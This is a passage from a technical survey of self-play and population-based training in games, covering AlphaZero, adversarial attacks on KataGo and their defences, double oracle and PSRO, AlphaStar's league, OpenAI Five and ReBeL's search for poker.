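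$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 ,$$
and uses the updated network in the next games.

The bonus directs the search to moves it has rarely visited. A move with probability 0.6 and 11 visits gets a bonus proportional to 0.05, and an unvisited move with probability 0.1 gets twice that. The first term of the loss is lowest when $v$ equals the average result, so a position that the player to move wins 60% of the time and otherwise loses should get a value of 0.2. The second term is lowest when $p = \pi$. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.5 and the search spends 600 of its 800 simulations on it, training pushes the probability towards 0.75. The last term keeps the weights small.

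Search is the improvement step, because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network suggests. The network then learns to suggest those moves without searching, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

In 100 games at one minute per move, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish 28 times and drew the other 72. It beat the shogi program Elmo 90 times and lost 8, and it won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Stockfish assumes that both sides always choose the best line, so one badly evaluated position can decide its move. AlphaZero averages over many positions, and Silver and colleagues suggest that this makes the network's errors tend to cancel out. Although the method is general, the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network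 trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

### What is proved about AlphaZero's method

AlphaZero resembles iterated best response because its opponent is always the latest version and it does not average past strategies. But a best response takes the opponent's strategy as fixed and exploits its mistakes, whereas AlphaZero's search chooses moves for both sides by the same rule, and so assumes the opponent also looks for the strongest move. With more simulations, the search comes closer to backward induction rather than to a best response against the current network.

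The same loop would provably solve a small game if the program kept a table with one value per position and repeatedly updated every value by looking one move ahead. Positions one move from the end would have the right values after the first pass, positions two moves from the end after the second, and so on. Search alone would also be enough with unlimited time. Silver and colleagues noted in the AlphaGo paper that Monte Carlo tree search eventually converges to optimal play.

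AlphaZero trains a network of limited size on the positions it happens to reach, using 800 simulations per move, and no theorem covers this procedure. The network can keep misjudging a type of position if self-play games rarely reach it, or if both sides make the same mistake when they do. Nothing guarantees that each new version is less exploitable than the last.

### Beating KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program trained in the same general way as AlphaZero. To test how exploitable such programs are, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries whose only goal was to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary did. This made it an approximate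 best response to KataGo. The adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and it used 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by making KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

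A second adversary, trained against this patched version with about 14% of KataGo's training computation, found a more serious weakness. It led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. These are its results against the strongest version of KataGo at the time, without the patch. The adversary itself always searched 600 positions per move:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
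|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimated that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions per move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. With 50 games, the last two rates could be off by more than ten percentage points, but search clearly helped, though it did not solve the problem.

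For most of these games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. This may be why searching further helped so little. Search averages the network's evaluations of many positions, which cancels errors in different directions, but here the network probably made the same error in most of the positions examined.

The adversary was a poor Go player, and amateurs could beat it. It also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had not trained against.

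In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, used the trick without a computer's help after studying the adversary's games. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, including games in which the bot started with nine extra stones. A professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several leading Go programs.

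Before KataGo lost to such an attack, Timbers and colleagues had used one to beat a similar program, a replica of AlphaZero, in 90% of games when the replica used no search and in 65% when it used 800 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues estimated that, with that much search, the replica was at least as good as a top-200 professional.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 50 of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated KataGo, and it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% when KataGo searched 100,000. The adversary still captured rings, in a slightly different way.

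Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, the first of which was this special training. They used later versions of KataGo, which had more than twice as much of it. A new adversary beat the strongest version from the end of 2023 in 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. Instead of using rings, it got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and the rule against repeating a position then prevented KataGo from recapturing. After KataGo's developer added examples of the new attacks to the training, another ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

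For the next defence, the team alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then a new adversary trained against the resulting version. Each version of KataGo soon beat the adversary it had trained against more than 95% of the time, and could also beat the earlier ones. The final adversary still won 42% of its games against the final KataGo when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary was trained without the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. It won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096.

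This procedure is close to iterated best response, with some memory of past opponents. Repeated best responses eventually cover everything an opponent can do in a small game, but in Go, nine rounds did not cover even the variations on a single trick. The researchers say that human players find the differences between the rings subtle and can defend against all of them about equally easily. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defence.

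The remaining defence was to use a different kind of network. KataGo and similar programs use convolutional networks, which build up their representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for whether stones are safe, and that the rule fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program played at about the level of the best humans when it searched 32,768 positions per move, but an adapted adversary beat it in 78% of games when the program searched 65,536.

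After ruling out convolution as the cause, the researchers named self-play as a likely one. A player who meets only opponents with the same strengths and habits may never have a reason to explore the positions that expose a shared mistake. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers tested only programs that had learned mainly by self-play, so they had no other training method for comparison. They also allow that a much deeper transformer or another kind of network might not have the weakness. They suggest training against a population of opponents, or using methods that aim directly at an equilibrium.

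A simpler remedy is to start training games from a wider range of positions. According to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026), AlphaZero starts every game from the empty board, while KataGo sometimes plays a few random moves first or slightly alters a position from an earlier game. Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit (2023) restarts games from stored positions that earlier games or searches reached. It learned faster than AlphaZero and became stronger in Connect Four and 9 × 9 Go. However, those results measure playing strength, and a stronger program is not necessarily harder to exploit.

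### Superhuman is not unbeatable

The designers of these programs claimed superhuman strength but never claimed to have found an equilibrium. They tested the programs in matches against the best available opponents, and AlphaZero won its matches. Wang and colleagues themselves point out that KataGo must have weaknesses, because nobody can compute optimal play in a game as complex as Go. A weakness that ordinary opponents never find matters little to someone who wants a strong practice partner.

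Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength, also cannot reveal this kind of weakness. They give each player a single number and predict results from the difference, so a player with a 230-point lead is expected to win about 79% of games. No set of ratings can fit results in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

KataGo, searching 4,096 positions per move, lost 97.3% of its games to the adversary. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, a perfect player averages at least 0 against anyone. KataGo's exploitability, averaged over both seats, is therefore at least about 0.95. The maximum is 1, the exploitability of a program that resigns on its first move. The result also contradicts the hope that self-play makes a program robust by always giving it an opponent of equal strength. Theorems about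 fictitious play do not justify this hope, because they require best responses that become exact and concern the average strategy.

Self-play can also cycle in games with perfect information when networks learn without search. *GARIP* (2026) froze players trained by plain self-play and trained a new opponent against each. In Connect Four, the new opponent won 79% of games however long the self-play had gone on. In another game, its win rate fell from 52% after 250 training updates to 28% after 1,000. The paper attributes the difference to cycling in Connect Four and proposes keeping the player close to a running average of its past, which restores a form of the averaging that AlphaZero left out. These were short training runs without search, so they are weak evidence about programs like KataGo.

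A program that beats every opponent it meets may still not play perfectly. Zhou and Riis (2022) distinguished "champions", which win matches, from "experts", which can find the right move in every position. They argued that self-play may produce only champions in impartial games, where both players have the same moves available. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) takes up this distinction.

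In Nim, the standard example, players take any number of counters from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning strategy is to leave pile sizes that, written in binary, have an even number of ones in every column. Piles of 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110) satisfy this, so the player to move loses against perfect play. With piles of 3, 5 and 7, the player to move wins by taking one counter from the largest. Changing any pile by one counter can reverse the result, so a network cannot evaluate a position by its similarity to those it was trained on.

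## Training against a population of opponents, 2003–2026

A program that trains only against its latest version can forget how to beat earlier ones, and it never faces styles of play that it doesn't produce itself. One remedy is to store a collection of strategies, called a population, and train each new strategy against a mixture of them. Fictitious play is a simple case of this, because replying to the opponent's average strategy means replying to a mixture of all its past strategies with equal weights. Later methods differ mainly in how they choose the weights.

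### The double oracle algorithm

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, studied a robot that must cross a building while an adversary's hidden sensors watch parts of it. This is a two-player zero-sum game in which each route is a row and each placement of the sensors is a column. There are too many routes to list, but a standard route-finding program quickly finds the best one against any given mixture of placements. Computer scientists call a subroutine that returns a best response an oracle, and the double oracle algorithm uses one for each player:

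1. Give each player one arbitrary strategy.
2. Solve the small game in which the players may use only their stored strategies, for example by linear programming. This gives each player a mixture.
3. Find each player's best response to the opponent's mixture among all the strategies in the full game.
4. If neither best response earns more than the player's mixture already does, stop. Otherwise, store the new strategies and go back to step 2.

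In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock, the run is short:

| Step | Stored strategies | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response in the full game | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 2 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 2 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | No gain possible | 0 |

The double oracle algorithm finishes in three steps, while fictitious play takes thousands of rounds to get close to an equilibrium. This is because double oracle recalculates the best weights for its stored strategies at every step, whereas the average in fictitious play approaches those weights gradually. Each double oracle step takes more computation, since it includes solving a game.

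In a finite game, the algorithm always ends at an equilibrium. Every step except the last stores at least one new strategy, and there are only finitely many to store, so the algorithm must stop. When it does, neither player can gain by switching to any strategy in the full game, so the two mixtures are an equilibrium. The two best-response payoffs also bound the game's value from above and below, as Brown's running totals do, so a user can stop early once the bounds are close enough. The proof that the algorithm reaches an equilibrium also holds for general-sum games, but there even solving the small game may take too long.

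The run above had to store every strategy because the only equilibrium uses all three. A run can also store every strategy when the equilibrium uses just one. Suppose two players each name a number from 1 to 100, and the player with the higher number wins 1 if it is exactly one higher and 0.5 otherwise. The only equilibrium is for both to name 100. If both players start with 1, the best response is 2, then 3, and so on, so they store all 100 numbers before stopping.

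McMahan and colleagues expected this to be rare in practice, since most of the possible detours are never worth taking. In one test the adversary had 328 possible sensor placements. The algorithm finished in 47 steps and 8.4 seconds and stored fewer than 50 placements. Solving the whole game by linear programming took 104 seconds.

### Policy-space response oracles

No program can compute an exact best response in a video game or a large poker game. In 2017 Lanctot and colleagues replaced the exact oracle with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and let the user choose any rule for weighting the stored strategies. They called the method policy-space response oracles (PSRO), "policy" being the reinforcement learning term for a strategy.

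PSRO keeps a payoff table with the average result of every stored strategy against every other, which it estimates by simulating games. A rule called the meta-solver turns this table into a mixture for each player. A new network then trains against opponents drawn from the mixture and joins the population, and more simulated games fill in its row and column of the table. Several older methods are special cases:

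| Weights on the stored strategies | Method |
|---|---|
| All on the newest | Iterated best response |
| Equal | Fictitious play |
| Equilibrium of the small game | Double oracle |

Weighting every strategy in the population equally reproduces fictitious play only if the population keeps duplicates. After 900 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, it would hold about 300 copies of each move, because adding another copy is the only way to give a strategy more weight. That is wasteful when each copy is a network that took hours to train.

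Lanctot and colleagues tested how much players overfit to their training partners. They trained pairs of players on a laser-tag game, then matched players from separate runs that differed only in their random starting points. On a small map, players trained together scored 30.4 points between them, while players from separate runs scored 20.0, a loss of 34%. On the largest map the loss was 72%. A parallel version of PSRO, which trained ten levels of strategies at once, reduced the losses to 5.5% on the small map and 15% on the largest.

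They also found drawbacks in replying only to the small game's equilibrium. The new strategy gets no training in situations that the equilibrium never reaches, and in games with several equilibria it may suit only one of them. They therefore gave every stored strategy a minimum weight. In Leduc poker, reserving 40% of the total weight for these minimums gave the least exploitable results, but 10% worked better against fixed, weaker opponents.

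### When a new strategy makes things worse

Adding a strategy to the population can temporarily make the players more exploitable. Suppose both players start with paper in a version of rock-paper-scissors where rock beats scissors for 2 points and other wins are worth 1. Each can win 1 by switching to scissors, so the duality gap is 2. Once both add scissors, the equilibrium of the game restricted to paper and scissors is to always play scissors. Each can now win 2 by switching to rock, so the gap rises to 4. It falls to zero only when the players add rock. Someone training large networks who runs out of time may therefore end up with a more exploitable strategy than an earlier one.

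The gap rises because the small game's equilibrium is computed without the replies that nobody has stored yet. Each player could instead choose the mixture of stored strategies that loses least to the best reply in the full game. The old mixtures remain available as the population grows, so this loss never increases. In the example, a player who has stored paper and scissors would play each half the time and lose at most 0.5 per round, so the gap would fall from 2 to 1 instead of rising to 4.

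*Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) and Anytime PSRO, which Stephen McAleer and colleagues proposed the same year, both train a new network against the opponent's population while the opponent keeps adjusting the weights on its policies to limit its losses. The guarantee holds only if the new network stays close to a best response throughout training.

PSRO also has a weakness in games with many decisions. Neural fictitious self-play eventually beat it in Leduc poker, and Lanctot and colleagues believe this is because neural fictitious self-play's average network can randomise accurately at every decision, while PSRO picks one strategy at the start of a hand and keeps it throughout. In 2021 McAleer and colleagues proposed a double oracle method that lets players switch between stored strategies at every information set. They proved that the number of steps it needs grows at most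 linearly with the number of information sets, whereas PSRO's can grow exponentially.

Methods with better guarantees have not yet produced clearly better results in training. In the 2025 comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, double oracle methods did no better than standard policy-gradient algorithms.

### Splitting a game into ratings and cycles

Populations are most useful in games where strategies beat each other in cycles. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, showed how to separate this part of a game from the part that a simple ranking explains. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the payoff to strategy $v$ against $w$, in a game where both players have the same strategies, so that $\phi(v,w) = -\phi(w,v)$. The game is *transitive* if every strategy has a rating $f$ and

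$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

It is *cyclic* if every strategy's average payoff against all the others is zero, so that any wins come with matching losses.

Every such game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. Let $f(v)$ be the average payoff of $v$ against all strategies. In the transitive part, $v$ gets $f(v) - f(w)$ against $w$. The values of $f$ average zero because every win in the table is someone else's loss. Subtracting the transitive part therefore leaves $v$ with an average payoff of $f(v) - f(v) + 0 = 0$, so the remainder is cyclic.

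In the version of rock-paper-scissors where rock's win over scissors pays 2, the average payoffs are 1/3 for rock, 0 for paper and −1/3 for scissors. Using these averages as ratings and subtracting the rating differences from the payoffs leaves ordinary rock-paper-scissors with every win worth 4/3. Rock has the highest rating, although the equilibrium plays paper half the time and rock only a quarter. The ratings also depend on which strategies are averaged, so listing scissors twice would raise rock's rating to 3/4 even though the players' options would be the same.

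In a transitive game, a strategy that beats the latest version also beats all earlier ones, so self-play makes steady progress. It also provides opponents of the right strength, since a learner that nearly always wins learns little from its results. In a purely cyclic game, self-play makes no such progress. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with the "disc game", in which a strategy is a point $(v_1, v_2)$ on a disc and its payoff against $(w_1, w_2)$ is $v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$. The best response to any point except the centre is the point on the edge a quarter turn clockwise from it. Iterated best response therefore goes round the disc forever, while the equilibrium strategy is the centre, which draws with everything.

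Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed a weighting rule for populations, rectified Nash response. Each strategy that the small game's equilibrium uses trains a successor only against opponents that it already beats or draws with. Training rock against paper would only make it more like scissors, and the population would lose variety. They tested the rule in Colonel Blotto, where two players each distribute 10 coins over three areas and the higher bid wins each area. After the same number of training steps, the resulting population beat those from equal weights, equilibrium weights and self-play. Self-play did worse partly because they counted only its final strategy. When they kept all of its past versions, it slightly outperformed both equal and equilibrium weights.

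A training method can produce populations that beat those of other methods without converging to an equilibrium. In 2020 McAleer and colleagues gave counterexamples in which rectified Nash response and Lanctot and colleagues' parallel version of PSRO both fail to converge, even in small games.

### The spinning top hypothesis

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues proposed that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top when strategies are arranged from weakest at the bottom to strongest at the top, and the width at each level represents how many strategies there beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because there are few ways to lose to everyone, wide in the middle, and narrow again at the top, where skill matters more than style.

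"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" (2020) proved that some games contain long cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Suppose each player can send the other $n$ bits of information through their choice of moves while both can still win or lose. Then for any table of wins and losses among $2^n$ strategies, the game contains strategies that produce those results. Each strategy uses its opening moves to signal its number. Both players then look up the winner in the table and play to produce that result. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for a cycle of 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies.

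The theorem relies on strategies that lose on purpose half the time, which nobody would play. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that it supports the wide middle of the spinning top but gives no information about the narrow tip. For the tip, they relied on experiments with nine games, including Connect Four, Go on a 3 × 3 board and StarCraft II. For most of the games, they built about 1,000 players from standard search programs, varying how far each looked ahead and including some that tried to lose. They then repeatedly found the equilibrium of the remaining players and removed the strategies it used, until none were left. The removed groups were largest at middling strength and small at the weakest and strongest levels.

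Games invented by theorists did not have this shape. In Blotto, the groups kept growing with strength because good players must spread their bids over more and more combinations.

The players in these experiments are a tiny sample of the possible strategies; tic-tac-toe alone has more than $10^{567}$ that behave differently. Deep searches also tend to agree on the best move, so part of the narrowing may come from how the researchers built the strong players. The cycle formed by KataGo, its adversary and human amateurs is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which every strategy at a higher level beats every one below.

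The hypothesis suggests how large a training population must be. If the population contains a whole group, any strategy that beats every member of that group must belong to a stronger one, because the group's equilibrium mixture loses to nothing in its own group or in weaker ones. In simulations, Czarnecki and colleagues repeatedly replaced the oldest strategy in a population with the weakest one that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, while those above a critical size almost always reached the strongest strategies. No size was enough in the disc game, and a single strategy was enough in a game with pure ratings. Nobody can work out the critical size for a large game in advance, because that would require searching the entire game.

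### AlphaStar's league

The most ambitious use of a population so far is AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Two players build bases and armies in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, with different units. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained a network for each race to imitate humans, using 971,000 recorded games. These networks already played better than 84% of ranked players.

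Reinforcement learning then continued in a "league" of 12 learning agents and frozen copies of their earlier versions, which numbered almost 900 by the end. The agents were of three kinds:

| Agent | Trains against | Restarts from the human-imitating network |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents (3) | 35% current main agents, 50% all frozen players, 15% past main agents that now beat it and past main exploiters | Never |
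| Main exploiters (3) | The current main agents, or earlier versions of them if it is losing badly | After every frozen copy |
| League exploiters (6) | All frozen players | After a quarter of frozen copies |

A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the current main agents, much as the adversaries did with KataGo, and the main agents then train against saved copies of it. League exploiters look for strategies that beat every player in the league. Exploiters do not need to be good all-round players, and frequent restarts keep them from becoming alike.

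Most of the matches against frozen players use *prioritised fictitious self-play*. Ordinary fictitious self-play picks past players with equal probability, so a strong agent spends most of its time beating opponents it has already mastered. Prioritised fictitious self-play picks each opponent with a probability proportional to

$$(1-x)^p,$$

where $x$ is the agent's win rate against that opponent and $p$ is a positive number that sets how strongly to favour difficult opponents. An opponent that the agent always beats never comes up.

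In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose the three frozen players always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, and the learner always plays rock. With equal weights, every strategy earns zero on average, so training does not push the learner to change. If a draw counts as half a win and $p = 2$, the weights are 0.25 for rock, 1 for paper and 0 for scissors. The learner then meets paper 80% of the time and loses 0.8 per game on average. Training pushes it away from rock, and stops pushing it to change only when it plays each move one third of the time. The weighting thus moves the learner's current strategy towards equilibrium, whereas equal weights would rely on its average strategy. Vinyals and colleagues describe the weighting as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result instead of the average one. Robinson's theorem does not cover these weights, and they give no convergence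 proof for the league.

They compared ways of choosing opponents in shorter runs with only Protoss main agents on a single map. The Elo ratings come from matches against a separate set of test players:

| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring difficult ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| The latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
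| Half latest version, half difficult past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained by self-play improved quickly but lost the ability to beat some of their past versions. Training against past versions prevented this but was much slower. Combining the two methods was as fast as self-play and as effective at preventing the loss as training against past versions. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

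Human data made a larger difference than any of this. Without it, the agent's rating was 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. The league improved an agent already trained on human data, and the experiments do not show that league training could have found good strategies without that data.

Vinyals and colleagues also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league, in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. The main agents therefore improved much as they would in a transitive game, while the exploiters supplied the variety. At each stage of training, the equilibrium of the whole league gave most weight to recent players, which suggests that the league was not cycling through the same strategies.

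In the final test, the three main agents played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. They won 61 of 90 games and reached Grandmaster, the highest rank, with all three races, placing above 99.8% of ranked players. Limits on reaction time and actions per minute kept AlphaStar roughly within human abilities. Its opponents did not know whom they were facing and could not study how it played, and Vinyals and colleagues state that the test does not measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play. Each agent in the test was also a single network, the last iterate of its training, rather than the equilibrium mixture of the league.

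*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave the league's exploiters specific goals to pursue, which made them much better at finding weaknesses. It also trained agents to model their opponent's strategy during the game.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI took a simpler approach to Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. Its program, OpenAI Five, used copies of one network to control all five characters on a team. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the game zero-sum by subtracting the opposing team's rewards from each team's own. The network played 80% of its games against itself and 20% against past versions. According to the survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), OpenAI Five kept a score for each past version and updated it after games against that version, so that training could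 concentrate on useful opponents. This resembles AlphaStar's weighting, but OpenAI Five had no exploiters and did not start by imitating humans.

After ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none in April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days to find out whether creative opponents could exploit it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 that the humans abandoned. It lost 42 games to 29 teams, some of which beat it more than once. The games used only 17 of Dota's 117 characters, which removed much of the variety that human teams rely on.

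The two projects' results do not settle which approach is better. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar played different games, and Berner and colleagues did not test every detail of their training separately because each experiment was so expensive. Both projects kept a large share of games against the current agent, in line with AlphaStar's ablations. Neither trained a new opponent against a frozen copy of its final program, the method that defeated KataGo.

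### Replies that training does not find

The double oracle algorithm stops at an equilibrium because an exact oracle finds a better reply whenever one exists. A trained network used as the oracle may miss one. If the oracle in rock-paper-scissors never finds scissors, the players store rock and paper, settle on paper, find nothing better and stop. The apparent gap is 0, but the true gap is 2. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point about any finite population, noting that a strategy that seems worse than the others may be part of a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet.

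If every trained reply earns within $\epsilon$ of a true best response and neither player finds an improvement, the duality gap is at most $2\epsilon$. But in a large game nobody knows $\epsilon$, so a better reply may exist even when training fails to find one.

In StarCraft, a good reply can be very hard to find. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units does worse at first if it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily. To discover that aircraft would win, it would have to try a precise sequence of thousands of actions by chance. Vinyals and colleagues gave this as a reason for starting from human games and penalising agents that strayed too far from them. This makes training less likely to find replies that no human has tried.

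Czarnecki and colleagues also warn that a network can learn to beat its chosen opponents while being easy for others to exploit, as AlphaStar's exploiters were. Such networks do no harm in a population as long as the weighting rule treats them as specialists, but they would in iterated best response, where each new strategy replaces the last.

Research in 2026 has mostly tried to reduce the computation needed to find replies. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) removes the games that PSRO plays only to fill in its payoff table. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) trains all players' replies on the same set of games instead of a separate set for each player. Using less computation allows more steps or longer training, which should make a missed reply less likely but does not restore the guarantee.

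*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses a language model as the oracle. The model writes each new strategy as a computer program, so people can read what the strategy does. It can propose an unusual plan without first finding it through thousands of random actions. It can also miss winning replies, though probably not the same ones a trained network would miss.

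## Search and regularisation in hidden-information games, 2017–2026

AlphaZero gets much of its strength from searching ahead, but its search fails when information is hidden, because a position's value then depends on how the players reached it. Fictitious play has a different problem in large games, because its convergence theorem is about the average strategy, and a program that stores its strategies as neural networks cannot simply average them.

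### Positions without a fixed value

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate the problem with search using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win earns 2 points instead of 1 if either player chooses scissors. At equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

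Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors with payoffs doubled whenever either chooses scissors. One moves first, and the other replies without seeing the move. At equilibrium, the first player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, and the positions after all three moves are worth 0. AlphaZero's search would compare these values, which give no reason to prefer the equilibrium mixture to always playing rock. But a first player who always plays rock loses 1 per round once the opponent notices and switches to paper. Rock is worth 0 only if the first player chooses it 40% of the time, whereas in chess a position's value does not depend on how likely the player was to move there.

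Two poker programs showed in 2017 that search could still help. Both played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which players choose how much to bet. Libratus computed a strategy for a simplified version of the game in advance, and during play it computed a more detailed one for the later betting rounds. It beat four top professionals by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. DeepStack searched a few moves ahead and used a neural network to evaluate the situations where the search stopped. The network learned from randomly generated situations instead of self-play, and DeepStack's designers needed expert knowledge of poker to generate useful ones.

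### Public belief states

A game with hidden information can be restated as an equivalent game without it. Brown and colleagues describe a card game in which each player receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, the player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, and the referee draws an action using the probabilities for the card the player actually holds. The two versions are strategically the same, but in the second all players have the same information.

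After every action, all players can update their beliefs about the cards. Suppose a player is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak card, and announces that they would always raise with the strong one and a third of the time with the weak one. If the referee then raises on their behalf, the probability that the card is strong rises from 1/2 to 3/4. A *public belief state* consists of everything both players have seen, together with these probabilities. With two players and 52 possible cards, there are 104 probabilities, one for each player and card.

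In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a single value, as a chess position does, so a network can learn to estimate it. AlphaZero's search still cannot be used directly, because a move in the referee's game is a list of 156 probabilities, one for each card and action, and there are infinitely many such lists. Brown and colleagues' program, ReBeL, therefore solves a small part of the game at a time:

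1. It takes the part of the game that begins at the current belief state and ends a few moves later.
2. It runs $T$ iterations of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) or fictitious play on this part. Where the part ends, a value network estimates what each possible hand is worth. These estimates change on every iteration, because the players' strategies determine the beliefs.
3. It adds the average values at the starting state to the network's training data.
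4. It picks an iteration at random, follows the strategies from that iteration to one of the end points, with some random moves by one player for exploration, and starts again from there.

Brown and colleagues proved two theorems about this procedure for two-player zero-sum games, with CFR as the solver. In the first, an idealised table replaces the network and returns the latest value computed for each belief state. The table's error is at most $C/\sqrt{T}$ at every belief state that could come up in play, where $C$ depends on the game.

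The second theorem covers play after training. If the network's error is at most $\delta$, neither player can gain more than a constant times $\delta$ plus a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$ by deviating, where $T$ is the number of iterations. The paper also multiplies the last term by $\delta$, presumably by mistake, since a program with a perfect network would then play perfectly after one iteration. Neither theorem bounds the error of a real network.

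The random choice of iteration matters because a program doesn't know a real opponent's strategy. Suppose the search for the first player in modified rock-paper-scissors stops at 40.1% rock, 40% paper and 19.9% scissors. If the program takes this as the opponent's exact strategy, its best reply is always paper, and an opponent who knows that can win 2 points every round with scissors. ReBeL instead picks a random iteration and assumes both players use the strategies from that iteration. It may then play pure rock in one game and pure paper in another, but its frequencies over many games are close to equilibrium.

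### Results with ReBeL

Brown and colleagues compared fictitious play and CFR, both inside ReBeL's search and on the whole game, in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game in which players bid on the total number of dice showing a face. They used an improved variant of fictitious play and 1,024 iterations throughout. The table gives exploitability, here half the sum of the two players' possible gains:

| Method | One die each, 5 faces | One die each, 6 faces | Two dice each, 3 faces |
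|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play, whole game | 0.024 | 0.039 | 0.057 |
| CFR, whole game | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ReBeL with fictitious play | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| ReBeL with CFR | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.017 |

Inside the search, fictitious play did nearly as well as CFR in two of the three games, probably because the network's errors limit both methods. On the whole game, CFR was far better. Running CFR on the whole game is the most accurate option here, but it becomes impractical as games grow.

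In no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat the professional Dong Kim by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69, so the lead is probably not luck, but its size is uncertain. Nobody can compute exploitability for the full game, but in a smaller version without betting in the first two rounds, ReBeL was about as exploitable as CFR after 125 iterations on that whole version. Strong poker programs typically use between 100 and 1,000 iterations. When Brown and colleagues trained the network on random belief states instead of self-play, it learned nothing useful.

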